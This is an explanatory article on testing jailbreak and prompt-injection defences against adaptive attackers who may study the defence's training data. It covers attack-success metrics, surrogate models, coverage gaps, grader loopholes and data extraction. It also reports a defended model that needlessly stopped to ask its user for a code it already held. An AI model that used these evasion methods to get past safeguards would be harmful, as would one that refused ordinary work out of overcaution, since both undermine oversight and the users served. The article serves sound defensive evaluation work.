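# Testing whether defences trained on known attacks withstand attackers who adapt and study the training data

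## What a trained defence is and what its robustness score measures

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to instructions and, increasingly, carries them out using software tools such as email or a web browser. Developers limit what a model may do, and some people try to get round those limits. One way is a *jailbreak*, an input that a user writes to make the model do something its developer forbids. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives a harmless example in which the developer's instructions contain the PIN 1234 and tell the model not to reveal it. A user who gets the model to reveal the PIN has jailbroken the model.

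In a *prompt injection*, someone secretly plants instructions in content that a model will read, hoping to make the model act against its user's wishes. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message might contain a line telling the assistant to send a greeting to a stranger. The injection succeeds if the assistant sends the greeting. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes five test tasks. The mildest is sending an innocuous email like this one, and the worst ends with stolen files and a ransom demand.

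A *trained defence* is a safeguard trained on examples of known attacks. It can be a *fine-tuned model*, which is a language model that the developer has trained further to resist those attacks, or a *guardrail classifier*, which is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe and blocks the unsafe ones. A guardrail doesn't change the main model, so a company can add one to a model it cannot retrain.

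### How developers make them

The recipe has four steps, which are rather different for the two kinds of defence. The fine-tuned example below is GPT-5-Mini-R, which Guo and colleagues trained. The guardrail example is Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba's Qwen team describes in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025).

1. **Collect attacks.** The Qwen team assembled 1.19 million samples, some annotated by people and some synthetic. It also paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of the same shape (how to make a bomb, how to make a cake), so that the classifier would not learn to fear the word "make". Guo and colleagues wrote task outlines with a gap where the attack goes. During training, an attacking model filled the gap by trying candidates on the current version of the defence and revising them. This is *online adversarial training*: new attacks appear as the defence learns. *SecPO* (2026) applies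 the same idea to prompt injection.

2. **Label them.** Several Qwen models voted on whether each unlabelled sample was safe, and the team checked the result against a small set that people had labelled. Guo and colleagues attached a short program to every task instead, which checks whether a reply broke the rule (for instance, whether it contains the PIN).

3. **Train.** Qwen3Guard learned to reproduce the labels. GPT-5-Mini-R learned by reinforcement: the model wrote several replies to each attack, the program scored them, and training made the high-scoring replies more likely.

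4. **Test on a reserved portion.** Guo and colleagues ran their attack-writing procedure on outlines they had kept out of training and froze the output as a test set. The Qwen team used public benchmarks. Its largest model averaged 90.0 on English prompts by F1, a measure out of 100 that combines how many unsafe cases a classifier catches with how many of its alarms are right. That average takes the better of two strictness settings on each benchmark. Either setting alone comes to about 86.

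Developers vary every step. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) had the model being defended write its own injections, whereas earlier work mostly filled in templates. *PIPETTE* (2026) varies the collection of attacks and the training method separately, to find out what a better collection adds. The test on the reserved portion can also be more or less demanding. A random tenth of the collection contains the same types of attack as the other nine tenths. A harder test uses a *held-out attack family*, a type of attack that the developer keeps out of training.

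### What the scores count

The usual result of such a test is an *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attempts, or of tasks, on which the attack achieves its goal. Some papers instead report robustness, which is one minus the ASR. The per-attempt and per-task rates can differ widely. When Guo and colleagues paid people to attack GPT-5-Mini-R, the attackers succeeded on 11.7% of tasks but on only 0.4% of attempts, because they made about 52 attempts per task. The per-task rate measures how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

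The score also depends on how attacks are judged to have succeeded, and the judge is usually another model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the judge's errors can distort the score. In its example, two systems each give way to exactly half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge's errors lean towards false alarms on one system and misses on the other, the measured attack success rates can be 60% and 46%.

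An ASR means little without a *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless inputs that the defence wrongly blocks, because a defence that blocks everything has an ASR of zero. A guardrail usually outputs a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which it blocks. Lowering the threshold misses fewer attacks but blocks more harmless inputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes guardrails that Anthropic trained with large pools of benign text to reduce wrong refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the successor system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier one. Some of the flagged traffic was presumably harmful, so the false-positive rate is probably slightly lower than the share flagged.

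The loss of helpfulness is harder to see in fine-tuned models, because nothing is visibly blocked. Dhouib and colleagues describe a defended model that was meant to change a password for its user. It received the verification code through one of its own tools but stopped and asked the user for the code, apparently because it had been trained to treat all tool output as suspect. Guo and colleagues found a similar problem when they left out the training tasks that penalise needless refusals. Average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

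### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Every collection of attacks is drawn from an *attack distribution*, a mix of attack types, wordings, languages and settings. Nobody knows the full range of possible attacks, and the common collections cover some kinds more than others. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, sorted thousands of records from public prompt-injection datasets by how each attack works. They found that widely used benchmarks for agents (models that act through tools) test only part of the range, and that adaptive attackers favour mechanisms those benchmarks underrepresent.

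A *static attack set* is a list of attacks that the tester fixes before testing the defence, without tailoring their wording to the model under test. An *adaptive attacker* changes the attack in response to how the particular defence works or answers. The attacker can be a person who reads the refusals and tries again, a search program, or a second language model. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses a language model trained by reinforcement against each target separately. The *attack budget* is the number of queries, or the amount of time, computing power or money, that the attacker may use.

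These two ways of testing produce two quantities that often go by the same name. Let $g$ be a task the attacker wants done, $a$ an attack, and $p(a,g)$ the probability that $a$ achieves $g$ against the defence. The *static score* is the average success over attacks from a fixed distribution $D$:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim D}\,[\,p(a,g)\,]$$

The *adaptive score* is the average over tasks of the best success the attacker can reach within a budget $B$. Writing $R_g(B)$ for all the attacks that the attacker could find for task $g$ on that budget:

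$$A(B) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\Big[\max_{a \in R_g(B)} p(a,g)\Big]$$

Suppose the attacker may also use the fixed attacks, so that $R_g(B)$ contains everything in $D$. On each task, the best attack in a set does at least as well as the average of some of the attacks in it. The same is then true when we average over tasks, so $A(B) \geq S$.

A low static score does not limit how high the adaptive score can be. If 99 of the 100 attacks on a list never work and one works on every task, the static score is 1% but the adaptive score is 100%, because the attacker uses the one that works. If all 100 fail but the attacker can find an unlisted attack that always succeeds, the static score is zero and the adaptive score is still 100%. A high static score is therefore enough to show that a defence fails, while a low one shows only that the adaptive score lies somewhere between that figure and 100%.

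Real defences can closely resemble the first case. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack one of their guardrails with questions about weapons of mass destruction. In 226,000 queries, the attackers found two serious weaknesses, fewer than one per 100,000 queries. An average over queries would therefore be close to zero, even though one of the two weaknesses was a universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find. This single strategy drew answers to all eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

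Nobody can measure the adaptive score exactly, because a test may miss the best attacks. The ASR from an adaptive test is therefore a lower bound on $A(B)$, and it can even fall below the static score if the testers don't try the fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) concludes that even the most favourable evaluation only fails to show that a defence is broken.

### Reading the gap between the two

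Papers now often report static and adaptive ASR side by side. When the difference is large, some of it may come from extra tries rather than from the attacker learning to exploit the defence. Language models answer with some randomness, so an attack that works with probability $p$ succeeds at least once in $K$ independent tries with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that this probability is about 98% when $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$. When CAISI repeated each of its injection attacks 25 times without changing a word, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A fair comparison gives the fixed attacks as many tries as the adaptive attacker had.

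Static and adaptive scores should also be compared on the same tasks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low static ASR reach up to 50.0% under adaptive attack. The static figure covers 420 cases, but the adaptive figure covers only 40, from a subset chosen for being vulnerable, because running every adaptive attack on every case would have cost too much. Some of the gap between the figures therefore reflects which cases the testers picked.

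CAISI's own comparison is cleaner in this respect. Its staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using some of the tasks in a simulated workplace, then tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest attack already known succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The model is now old, and its resistance came from its developer's general training, not from a defence that CAISI could inspect. But extra tries do not explain so large a difference, because each figure is for a single attack.

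### When an opponent picks the test cases

Testing on a reserved portion of the data is standard practice in machine learning and works for most purposes. A developer who wants to know how well a program will read handwritten postcodes hides some of the examples, trains on the rest, and measures the error on the hidden ones. The estimate is good because the postcodes the program reads later will resemble the ones collected. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) calls this the stationarity assumption, meaning that the data a classifier receives in use follow the same distribution as the data its designers collected. Cross-validation, which repeats the split several times, also relies on this assumption.

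An opponent who chooses the cases breaks that assumption. Suppose a guardrail misses one attack in a hundred on its reserved portion. If attackers kept sending the same mix, that rate would stay about the same. But an attacker who works out what the missed attacks had in common will send only attacks of that kind, and nearly all of them will get through. The miss rate rises even though the guardrail hasn't changed, because the 1% was accurate only for the original mix of attacks.

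The space of possible attacks on a language model also has no obvious boundary, because an attack can be any text. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with earlier research on image classifiers. That research typically let the attacker change each pixel only by a small fixed amount, so testers at least knew what they had to search. A collection of attacks on language models can be very large and still leave out whole types.

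The static score is still useful, because many attackers copy what they find online and a defence that stops known attacks will stop many of them. But testers also want to know how far a good score on known attacks predicts resistance to an attacker who adapts. The examples so far are discouraging. One fine-tuned model that Nasr and colleagues attacked had an attack success rate of 2% on a benchmark's fixed attacks and 96% under an adaptive search.

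An attacker may also have *dataset access*, meaning they can read the examples on which the defence was trained. This is a realistic assumption for some defences, because OpenAI published the IH-Challenge tasks and *SecPO* released its optimised injections. The attacker could search the data for a *coverage gap*, a kind of attack that is missing or rare in it and that the defence handles badly. They could also train a *surrogate model*, a private copy of the defence made from the same or similar data, and test attacks on it without querying the real one.

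The training data may also help a defence against attackers who study it. Someone who reads a broad, well-made collection might find no gap worth exploiting, and would have lost time they could have spent attacking. Guo and colleagues came close to testing whether the data helps attackers. They reversed the reward on their own training tasks, so that a model earned points for breaking GPT-5-Mini-R instead of for resisting attacks. The model's success rate started low and rose during training. But they ran no matching attacker without the tasks, so we don't know how much of the rise came from the training data.

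## Deciding what the attacker is assumed to know

An adaptive attacker's success depends partly on what they know at the start. Someone with a copy of the defence on their own computer can try millions of inputs unobserved, while someone who can reach it only through a chat window may lose their account after a few hundred. A tester must choose which attacker to imitate, and readers need to know that choice to interpret a reported attack success rate.

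### Four things an attacker may know

Researchers settled on a notation for this while studying spam filters and malware detectors. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a review of research on attacks against machine learning, describe the attacker's knowledge as a list of four components:

$$\theta = (\mathcal{D}, X, f, w)$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, meaning the examples and their labels. (The curly letter distinguishes it from the attack distribution $D$ in the static score.)
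- $X$ is the feature set, which is whatever the classifier takes in about each input. A simple spam filter takes in word counts. A guardrail classifier usually takes in the text itself.
- $f$ is the learning algorithm, including the type of model and the objective that training optimises.
- $w$ is the set of learned parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training produces.

A hat over a component means that the attacker has only a substitute for it. Four combinations matter most here:

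| Attacker's position | Knowledge | What the attacker works with |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | $(\mathcal{D}, X, f, w)$ | The defence itself |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data | $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, X, f, \hat{w})$ | A copy trained on similar examples |
| Limited knowledge, true data | $(\mathcal{D}, X, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$ | A different kind of model trained on the real examples |
| Query-only access | $(\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \hat{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$ | The defence's answers, plus guesswork |

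An attacker with perfect knowledge can run the defence privately. Because they have the weights, they can also calculate which changes to an input would move its score in the direction they want, rather than relying on trial and error.

An attacker with surrogate data collects examples from a source similar to that of the defence's training data and trains a surrogate model on them. If the attacker can query the real defence, they can label these examples with its outputs, so that the surrogate learns the defence's mistakes as well as its correct outputs.

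The attacker who studies the training data is in the "true data" row. In Biggio and Roli's version of the surrogate-learner case, the attacker has only substitute data. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) defines the case in which the attacker has the actual training set, for instance because it is public, but doesn't know the learning algorithm. It also includes an attacker who knows the algorithm but finds it too hard to optimise attacks against it directly, and so trains a surrogate that is easier to optimise against.

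Biggio and Roli call query-only access "zero knowledge", but they add that the attacker always knows something. An attacker who knows what a classifier is for also knows roughly what kind of data its developers trained it on. For example, someone attacking a guardrail against questions about weapons can guess that the training data included such questions.

Many language model developers release a model's weights but not its training data, which gives the attacker $w$ without $\mathcal{D}$, a combination missing from the table. Also, $\theta$ doesn't record whether the attacker can query the defence. An attacker with both a published training set and an account on the product is in a much stronger position than one with the training set alone, so a test report should give the number of queries separately.

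The components also overlap. If the training procedure involves no randomness, anyone with $\mathcal{D}$, $X$ and $f$ can repeat it and get $w$ exactly. Neural networks start from random weights and usually see their examples in random order, so repeating the training gives a model that behaves similarly but makes somewhat different mistakes. An attacker who has the whole training set of a fine-tuned language model therefore still lacks the model, and may also lack the base model the developer started from.

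### Why test against a well-informed attacker

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle. The reason is that enemies eventually learn a cipher's design by capturing equipment or bribing clerks, and replacing the design takes years, while a key can be replaced in minutes.

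It isn't obvious which part of a trained defence corresponds to the key. The weights are a plausible candidate if they stay on the developer's servers. The training data are a poor candidate because annotators and contractors handle them, much of the material often comes from public collections, and a developer who learns of a leak can't quickly produce a million new examples. A defence that works only while its training data stay secret therefore relies on something the developer can't protect well or replace quickly.

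There is also a logical reason. Write $A_\theta(B)$ for the adaptive score of the best attacker who has knowledge $\theta$ and budget $B$. An attacker can always ignore something they know, so if $\theta'$ contains everything in $\theta$ and more, then

$$A_{\theta'}(B) \geq A_\theta(B)$$

A defence that holds against the best informed attacker also holds against every less informed attacker with the same budget. A defence tested only against an uninformed attacker may still fail against an informed one. Biggio and Roli therefore treat perfect knowledge as the setting for a worst-case evaluation.

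The inequality applies to the best possible attackers, though, and testers can only use those they can hire or program. A team that spends two of its five days reading a dataset could easily do worse than a team that spends all five attacking. A failed attack by a well-informed but unskilled team is therefore little evidence that the defence is strong.

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) make the opposite complaint in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, that tests often assume the attacker knows too much. They point out that most security products that use machine learning are proprietary, so a test that gives the attacker full knowledge misrepresents the threat to those products. This is a fair objection to treating a worst-case figure as a forecast, but a weaker one to running the test, because testers can run the same attack at two levels of knowledge and report the difference as a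 measure of how much secrecy helps the defence. For the training data, the cleanest comparison is between matched human teams with and without the dataset, which a later section covers.

### What the training data are good for

The most obvious way for an attacker to use the defence's training data is to build a surrogate model. The examples are already labelled, so the attacker can develop attacks that work offline before sending any queries that the developer's monitoring could detect. A guardrail is easier to imitate than a fine-tuned model because it does one narrow job, and a small classifier trained on the same labels may imitate it tolerably. A fine-tuned model's resistance also depends on what it learned before the defensive training, which the defence dataset doesn't contain.

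An attacker can also look for coverage gaps by sorting and counting the examples. If a collection has 50,000 attacks in English and 40 in Swahili, or thousands of injections in emails and none in calendar entries, a reader will notice within an hour. The attacker can expect weaknesses in these gaps because training constrains a classifier only where there are examples. Elsewhere, its output is a by-product of what it learned about other inputs. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, use the term "blind spots" for regions with few examples that a classifier nevertheless labels as legitimate. A gap in the data is only a hint, however, because the defence may still generalise well to calendar entries.

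Training data can also reveal surface regularities, features that go with one label in the collection but have nothing to do with whether an input is harmful. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers exploited these early on by adding "good words", which are common in legitimate email, to lower the filter's score. The spammers had to guess those words from a reference vocabulary, but someone with the training set could count them. If every injection in a collection contains an imperative sentence and no harmless document does, a defence could score very well by detecting imperatives, and an attacker who had read the data would know to write an injection without one. The Qwen team paired harmful and harmless prompts of the same shape to remove such regularities, and a reader of the data could check how thoroughly the team did so.

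Finally, the labels show where the labellers drew the line between allowed and forbidden. Written policies tend to be vague about borderline cases, but a labeller has to mark each example as safe or unsafe. An attacker can read the borderline examples marked safe and word a request to resemble them. The same applies when a program does the labelling. Suppose a program decides whether a model has revealed the PIN 1234 by looking for those four digits in the reply. Training would never have penalised a reply that spelled the number out in words, and anyone who read the program could see that. Testers have to decide in advance whether a request that falls just on the permitted side of the labels counts as an attack, because if the labels are wrong, the defence may be doing exactly what its developer trained it to do.

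### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose there are three families of attack, A, B and C. The attacks in the training data are 80% A and 20% B, with none from C. The trained defence misses 1% of attacks from A, 5% from B and 60% from C.

The developer tests on a reserved portion with the same mix as the training data. The catch rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.982$$

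or 98.2%.

An attacker who has read the training data, and who knows that attacks like C exist, notices that C is missing and uses nothing else. They succeed on 60% of attempts. An attacker without the data picks a family at random each time and succeeds on $(1\% + 5\% + 60\%)/3 = 22\%$. If both may make five attempts and the attempts are independent, their chances of at least one success are

$$1 - 0.4^5 \approx 99\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.78^5 \approx 71\%$$

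The uninformed attacker would need 19 attempts to do as well as the informed one does in five. Here the training data mainly save search effort and don't enable anything that was impossible without them. An attacker with a script and no rate limit can make the 14 extra attempts with almost no extra effort.

Knowing which family the defence handles worst saves an attacker more attempts when there are more families to search. Suppose there are 100 families, and the defence misses 1% of attacks from 99 of them and 60% from C. An uninformed attacker who picks families at random succeeds on only 1.59% of attempts, or about 8% of the time within five, and needs 286 attempts to match the informed attacker's chance of success in five. Suspending accounts after 20 blocked requests would therefore stop most uninformed attackers but hardly any informed ones.

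The example depends heavily on three assumptions. First, it treats attempts as independent. Real attempts rarely are, because a defence that blocks one attack from C will tend to block close variants of it, so the 99% is too high. Second, it assumes that the uninformed attacker keeps choosing families at random. Such an attacker would stop doing so as soon as C worked, and would need to search only once, not once per task. Over a long campaign, the two attackers would end up with similar success rates. Third, it assumes that the defence is weak against the missing family. If the defence missed only 2% of attacks from C, an informed attacker who relied on C would do slightly worse than one who picked families at random.

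### What older experiments found

The classic experiments on attacker knowledge are still useful because they varied that knowledge under controlled conditions. However, they were not designed with language models in mind. They used small classifiers, and the attacks were numerical changes to an image or a file.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Each detector counted how often about 100 structural keywords appeared in a file, and learned from 500 files, roughly half of them malicious. The attacker could add keywords to a malicious file but not remove any, since removing them tends to break the file. An attacker with perfect knowledge could almost always get past the simplest detector, which was linear, by adding 5 to 10 keywords. That detector was set to a threshold at which it wrongly blocked 0.5% of harmless files.

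The attacker with limited knowledge had 100 files from outside the detector's training set, which was five times as large. They labelled the files by querying the detector, then used them to train a surrogate model. Attacks built on the surrogate succeeded only slightly less often than attacks built with perfect knowledge. Results were similar when the attacker used the files' true labels instead of the detector's answers, so the queries added little. The keywords that the attacks added most often, such as the one that marks a page layout, occur mainly in legitimate files. The detectors had relied on this superficial pattern, which the attacker could find with only 100 files.

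Examples could even help an attacker who already had the weights. Against neural networks, attackers who followed only the detector's score often got stuck, because small edits barely changed the score. When they also made their files more like the kinds common among legitimate examples, they evaded detection much more often.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, asked what determines whether an attack built on a surrogate also works on the target. An attack that does so is said to *transfer*. For small changes to an input, they derived an approximate answer. Let $\nabla \ell$ be the target's gradient, the direction in which a change to the input increases the target's error fastest, and let $\phi$ be the angle between that direction and the surrogate's. An attack of size $\varepsilon$ built on the surrogate then increases the target's error by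 about

$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \,\lVert \nabla \ell \rVert \cos \phi$$

An attacker using a surrogate gets a fraction $\cos \phi$ of the effect they would get with perfect knowledge, where $\phi$ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. On this account, training data are valuable to the extent that they bring the two gradients closer together. The formula doesn't apply directly to text, because rewording a sentence is not a small step in a numerical space, but it does explain why an inexact surrogate can still be useful.

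In their main experiment, Demontis and colleagues trained targets to tell handwritten eights from nines using 5,900 images, and trained surrogates on 5,900 different images without querying the targets. Many attacks built on the surrogates also worked on the targets. The best surrogates were usually simple, because complicated models learned quirks of their own training examples that the targets didn't share. Simple surrogates trained on a fifth of those images, about 1,180, did nearly as well. A second experiment, on malicious Android apps, gave broadly the same results. So attackers in these experiments didn't need the true training data or much substitute data.

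A perfect-knowledge test may not show the most damage an attacker can do. In the same paper's experiments on *poisoning*, where the attacker plants bad examples in the training data before the target learns from them, attacks built on a surrogate sometimes did more damage than attacks built on the target itself. This was probably because the surrogate was smoother and the search found better attacks on it.

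Suciu and colleagues varied the attacker's knowledge one component at a time. Their scheme, FAIL, stands for features, algorithms, instances (the training examples) and leverage. Leverage is the share of the input that the attacker can change, so it measures power and not knowledge. Their first target was a neural network that reads handwritten digits, and they made 100 attacks in each condition:

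| What the attacker had | Attacks that worked on the target |
|---|---|
| Full knowledge, including the weights | 80% |
| No view of the edges of the training images (two versions) | 3% and 7% |
| A network with one layer fewer | 10% |
| A network with narrower layers | 20% |
| 70% of the training images | 18% |
| 80% of the training images plus new ones from the same source | 19% |
| Power to change 18%, 41% or 62% of the image | 4%, 34% and 80% |

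When the attacker's success rate fell from 80% to 18%, the attacker had lost the weights as well as 30% of the training data, and had to train a copy. The drop therefore cannot be attributed to the missing data alone. The attackers in the rows on different networks apparently still had the whole training set, which makes them a direct test of an attacker with the true data and a surrogate learner. They succeeded only 10% or 20% of the time, so most of the drop seems to come from losing the weights. The results do not include an attacker who had all the images and the right network design but had to train a fresh copy.

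These results are much less favourable to surrogates than those of Demontis and colleagues. Differences between the attacks probably explain part of this. Demontis and colleagues pushed each input as far past the target's boundary as the rules allowed, so an attack could work even if the surrogate was slightly wrong. Suciu and colleagues also required the target to mistake the digit for a particular one of the other nine, which is harder to achieve than making it confuse an eight with a nine.

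The best comparison for measuring the value of the data alone comes from a second experiment by Suciu and colleagues, who poisoned a detector of malicious Android apps. They made 1,717 attacks in each condition. An attacker who knew 8,514 of the real training apps succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 21% for an attacker who had the same number of similar apps from outside the training set. The success rate was 29% with 43,865 similar apps and 50% with all 85,148 real training apps.

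These figures count only attacks that the attacker launched after seeing them work on the surrogate. If the attacker had launched every attack, the rates would have been 27% with 8,514 real apps, 24% with 8,514 similar ones and 39% with 43,865 similar ones. Using real apps instead of the same number of similar ones thus raised the rate by a few percentage points, while using more apps raised it considerably more. The 50% for the full set is also the perfect-knowledge result, because the data and the algorithm practically fix the weights of this linear detector. Poisoning results may also overstate how much the real examples would help an attacker who only sends inputs to a finished defence, because Suciu and colleagues found that planted examples worked better when the genuine examples they imitated were also in the training set.

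Hiding features protected the Android detector better than hiding anything else. When the attacker didn't know all the features, at most 12% of attacks succeeded. Most defences of language models can't use this kind of secrecy because their input is text, which everyone can read. A guardrail that monitors the main model's internal activations would be an exception.

### How an outsider gets the data

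Attackers can get the training data most easily when the developer publishes it, as with the IH-Challenge tasks and the injections released with *SecPO*. Developers have reasons both to publish and to withhold the data, and comparing red teams with and without it can inform that choice. A developer may also publish only part of the data. With online adversarial training, for example, they may release the tasks but not the attacks generated during training. An outsider can then see which situations the training covered and how the developer judged replies, but not the wording of the attacks used in training, though they could generate comparable attacks by running the same procedure. Reports of tests in which attackers have access to the dataset should therefore state which attacks, labels, grading programs and harmless examples they received.

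Shared sources are a second route, and probably the most common. Developers draw on the same limited set of public jailbreak and prompt injection collections. An outsider who downloads the popular ones has at least surrogate data for most defences, and much of the actual training data for some. The Android results suggest that this would give them much of the benefit of having the actual training data. They would still lack any data the developer added privately, which might fill the gaps in the public collections.

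The third route is to extract the data from the model. Language models memorise some of their training data and can repeat it. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover alignment data, by which they mean the curated examples developers use to steer a model's behaviour, including examples for mathematics and reasoning as well as safety. Their method depends on the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies, which developers introduce late in training, together with the alignment data. Given the opening marker and no question, a model tends to produce text like the examples it saw at that stage.

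Barbero and colleagues generated a million samples in this way from OLMo 2 13B, an open model whose developers have published its training data. They compared each sample with the 939,000 examples used in the first stage of fine-tuning. Comparing the texts character by character, they found almost no matches. One sample had the same arithmetic problem as a training example but different wrong answers in its multiple-choice list, and the two scored only 70% similar on this measure. The researchers found far more matches when they compared the texts by meaning, using a separate model to convert each text into a list of numbers. They conservatively estimate that character matching undercounts what can be extracted by a factor of at least ten.

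The researchers tested whether the extracted data could replace the original dataset, though they give no single figure for the share they recovered. They took about 930,000 extracted examples, filtered them with another model, and used them to train a smaller OLMo model from the same starting point as the official version. On most of eight benchmarks, it scored close to a model trained on the real data (0.592 against 0.595 on a reading test, for example). It did clearly worse on following precise instructions (0.503 against 0.662) and on mathematics problems (0.171 against 0.208). The researchers suspect that the extracted set contained too few instruction-following examples. They also recovered some examples word for word from a model trained by reinforcement learning, which is surprising because that method doesn't train a model to reproduce its examples.

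These results are less useful to someone attacking a trained defence than they first appear. Barbero and colleagues report no separate result for safety examples, let alone for examples of attacks. The model was also more likely to reproduce an example if similar ones had appeared earlier in its training or if the dataset contained many versions of it. Rare kinds of example are therefore the most likely to be missing from the output, so an attacker looking for gaps in the real dataset's coverage would find many that don't exist. Extracted data should be better for training a surrogate than for finding gaps.

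The method also works only on open models, where the user controls the markers. An attacker with an open model already has its weights and can test attacks on it privately without the training data. Extraction would be more useful against a closed defence, but the companies that run closed models insert the markers themselves. Barbero and colleagues think an outsider might be able to imitate the markers, but they leave the question to future work.

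Later research on closed models has looked at other kinds of text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) concerns whether commercial models will reproduce books they were trained on. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) analyses the risk from an outsider who has only a commercial interface, and covers both exact and approximate copies of protected training text. Neither covers alignment data, so the risk for the defensive training sets of closed models remains unmeasured. Training data should be even harder to extract from a closed guardrail that returns only "safe" or "unsafe", since it produces no text in which a training example could appear. An outsider could still query it and use its answers to label their own examples, as the attackers of the PDF detectors did.

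## Testing on attacks the defence has not seen

When developers report a score on "unseen" attacks, they have tested the defence on attacks kept out of training. An unseen attack may differ from a training example by only one name, or it may use a technique that nobody had thought of when training ended. The table lists five kinds of held-out test, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| What is new in the test | What a good score suggests | What it leaves open |
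|---|---|---|
| Strings from known families | The defence learned more than the exact wording of its examples | Every other kind of attack |
| Attack families | The defence recognises something that several techniques share | Techniques unlike any in the test |
| Languages or settings | What the defence learned in English emails, say, carries over to Swahili or to calendar entries | Unfamiliar techniques and goals |
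| Goals | The defence recognises an attack whatever the attacker wants | Unfamiliar techniques in pursuit of those goals |
| Prompts that someone wrote privately after training | The score doesn't come from having seen the test prompts | Whether attackers think like the people who wrote them |

The order is only rough, because a familiar technique in a new language can be harder to catch than a new technique in English. The last row differs from the others because it concerns who could have seen the prompts, and a private set of routine jailbreaks may be quite easy to catch.

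### Why a random split is too easy

Many attack collections grow from a small number of seeds. Someone writes a template, and then a script fills it with different requests or a language model paraphrases it. A random split scatters these siblings across the training and test portions. If every seed has five variants and a random fifth of the collection goes into the test, the chance that a given test prompt has at least one sibling in training is

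$$1 - 0.2^4 \approx 99.8\%$$

With only two variants per seed it is still 80%. A defence can therefore do well by recognising templates it has already met.

Even a large set of attacks can be too uniform to show whether a detector has learned anything general. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines a public set of jailbreaks in which every prompt contains the same underlying request, and the prompts differ mainly in the string that follows it. A detector could get a perfect score by recognising that request. The paper rebuilds the set with 850 different requests to test whether detectors had learned more than this.

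A worse problem is *contamination*, in which the test prompts are in the training data. This easily happens by accident because developers collect attacks from the same public sources that testers use. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that a later search of its guardrail's training data found overlap with 21.3% of the 1,964 prompts in Aegis-2.0, a public test set, including 176 word-for-word matches. The search could not detect translated prompts. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, reports that the classifier's training data included the test portion of a benchmark its developers were planning to use.

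These developers searched their training data for test prompts and published what they found, but outsiders usually can't run the same check. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), an audit of prompt-injection detectors, could search the training data of only two, because the other detectors' developers don't publish enough. Even a defence dataset that contains no test prompts may not be enough, since the base model could have been trained on those prompts before the defensive training began. *Gate AI* (2026), a security vendor's account of its own evaluation, describes this as almost certain for the popular public injection sets.

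### How far word counts get

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 defences. One was a deliberately crude random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on each prompt. The trees used only the individual words and punctuation marks, without their order. Zizzo and colleagues removed duplicates from 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, trained the forest on 80% of the remaining prompts, and tested it on a sample of the rest.

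The researchers measured performance partly by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The random forest reached 0.99, and three language models they fine-tuned on the same data reached between 0.994 and 0.996. Although the forest ranked prompts almost as well as the language models, it would have made a poor filter without a lower blocking threshold. At the threshold it actually used, it caught 61.8% of attacks, while DeBERTa, the best of the three language models, caught 96.3%.

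On datasets that none of these four had trained on, the forest's AUC fell to 0.951 and it caught only 39.6% of attacks. DeBERTa still caught 91.0%, but its false-positive rate rose from about 0.4% to 2.9%, judging by the precision figures Zizzo and colleagues report. The forest's accuracy rose from 93.8% to 97.9% because attacks made up only 3.5% of the prompts in the new datasets, so even a guardrail that blocked nothing would have been 96.5% accurate.

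If single words separate most attacks from harmless prompts, a test on those prompts can't show whether a more sophisticated guardrail has learned what makes a prompt an attack or only which words go with attacks. Researchers call reliance on such surface regularities *shortcut learning*. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a similar result for detectors that read a language model's internal activations. A simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs was nearly as accurate as those detectors, at 84% to 100%.

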